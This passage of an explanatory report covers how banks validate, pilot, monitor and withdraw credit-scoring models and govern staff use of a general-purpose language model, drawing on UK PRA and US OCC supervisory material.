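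The score may still be useful if it ranks firms correctly. Suppose firms with predicted default rates of 1%, 2% and 4% actually defaulted at rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10%. The bank could then multiply every prediction by 2.5. But if the actual rates were 4.5%, 5% and 5.5%, the score would barely separate strong firms from weak ones, and the bank would need a new model that used the firms' own accounts.

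Past loans can't show what a larger limit does, because loan officers gave the larger limits to stronger firms. The bank could find out with a pilot of 1,000 firms, randomly giving half a limit of $5,000 and the other half $10,000. Before the pilot starts, reviewers outside the business team should approve the triggers for a review and for withdrawal:

| Measure | Expected | Review the model | Withdraw it |
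|---|---|---|---|
| Firms at least 30 days late after six months | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| Actual defaults divided by predicted defaults | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Average share of the limit in use | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Firms in trades that were rare among the test loans | 5% | 10% | 20% |

Late payments matter because defaults take up to a year to appear. The bank expects 40 of the 1,000 firms to be late after six months. If firms got into trouble independently, the chance of seeing 60 or more by luck would be well under 1%. But their troubles are related, so a cluster of late payers might only reflect a bad winter in one town. The bank should still review the card model, because it was not designed to handle such clusters.

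A risk officer outside the lending team should be able to order the model withdrawn, and loan officers would then go back to setting credit limits by hand. Firms already in the pilot should generally keep their limits, since suddenly cutting a firm's credit could cause the default the bank is trying to avoid.

### How well banks do this

US regulators keep the results of bank examinations confidential, so most of the public evidence comes from the UK. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has a set of model-risk principles, SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. They cover all types of model, according to the PRA's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025).

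Banks have applied the principles unevenly. *The PRA's AI roundtable*, by the consultancy Jaywing, reports that a review by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) found banks applying several core expectations inconsistently, particularly for AI models. In *UK Deposit Takers Supervision* (2026), a letter to chief executives, the PRA still had to tell banks to prioritise fixing known shortcomings. Senior model-risk staff at 10 banks and building societies told the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) that early experiments with AI had exposed gaps in how their firms classified, inventoried, monitored and validated models. A bank with a poor inventory is unlikely to notice that someone has reused a card model for a new purpose.

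Kalantzaki (2025) lists common findings from model validation, including data that under-represent minority groups and rare kinds of fraud. Another common finding is a misleading measure of success. For example, if 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, a model that approves every payment is 99.9% accurate but catches no fraud.

A model can also end up in unfamiliar conditions without anyone choosing a new use for it. The PRA reviewed auditors' reports on how banks estimate loan losses and found that current credit risks differed from those existing models were built to capture, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA issues Dear CFO letter on IFRS 9 expected credit losses* (2025).

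Banks may also struggle to switch a system off. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* describes a June 2026 survey in which 72% of 230 banking professionals named shutdown procedures or reporting AI failures to regulators as their least-prepared area. CIMCON overstates this result when it concludes that nearly three in four banks aren't confident they could do these things. The survey counted people rather than banks, and someone's least-prepared area may still be adequate. None of this evidence shows how often banks reuse models without a review, which would be the most useful figure for judging the method.

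### A language model with hundreds of small uses

Somebody had to propose the card model's one new use, but staff can start using a general chatbot for hundreds of tasks without proposing any of them, such as summarising complaints, drafting letters or checking spreadsheets. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC found that banks use generative AI and agents mainly to improve productivity and customer experience.

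Approving each use separately would take a lot of staff time. Suppose staff use the model in 400 ways and each review takes 40 hours. That is 16,000 hours, or a year's work for 10 reviewers. If the supplier changes the model four times a year and the bank repeats every review each time, the bank needs 40 reviewers. Sorting the uses by how much they affect customers makes the work manageable. The bank could spend 200 hours on each of the top 10 uses, 25 hours on each of the next 40, and half an hour on each of the remaining 350. Two reviewers could do that in a year, although repeating the work after every update would still take eight reviewers.

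The OCC recommends a similar approach in its November 2026 framework for examiners. It suggests rating a system by the potential consequences of failure, how much authority the system has and how closely people supervise it, not by how sophisticated it is (OCC, 2026). A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, and assess each use before deployment and after material changes. But the framework sets no new expectations for banks. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, also have a new set of questions and risk tiers for examining AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

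Some people in banking think the existing method can still work. Lindsey Johnson of the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, argues in *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking* that the method's core principles are a good starting point. Because nobody can test every scenario in advance, Johnson suggests relying more on continuous monitoring, audits and automatic "circuit breakers". Meghji similarly advises banks to extend their existing programmes and document where those programmes are hard to apply, for instance because the model's answers vary or the supplier keeps updating it.

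Others doubt it. The Bank Policy Institute, another trade group, complained that outdated frameworks delay useful AI tools, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services* reported that several participants in Bank of England roundtables praised SS1/23 as pragmatic, but that firms also suggested existing approaches might not be sustainable as AI spreads. The American Banker essay accepts that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models but criticises regulators for removing it without a replacement.

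Much of this disagreement is about validation before release. Johnson is right that it can't cover everything, but monitoring is a good substitute only when mistakes show up quickly. A circuit breaker can stop a program that sends too many payments, but it can't detect a misleading summary of a firm's accounts that leads to a bad loan a year later. The bank should therefore fully validate the few uses that influence lending or move money, and approve the rest as a group with clear limits. It should also run a common set of tests after every update, because all 400 uses depend on the same model and could go wrong on the same day.

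Even then, a use can change gradually. A loan officer might first ask the chatbot to tidy up a memo, later to summarise an applicant's accounts, and eventually to say whether to approve the loan. The inventory would still list the use as drafting. A random sample of conversations could easily miss the change, so reviewers should search for conversations containing applicants' financial details.

The bank's logs also don't record what staff do through personal accounts and browser extensions. The American Banker essay argues that a bank's inventory should cover both. It also points out that a policy against unapproved tools isn't enough unless the bank can show that staff follow it. Banks can make compliance easier by providing an approved chatbot good enough that staff have little reason to use another.
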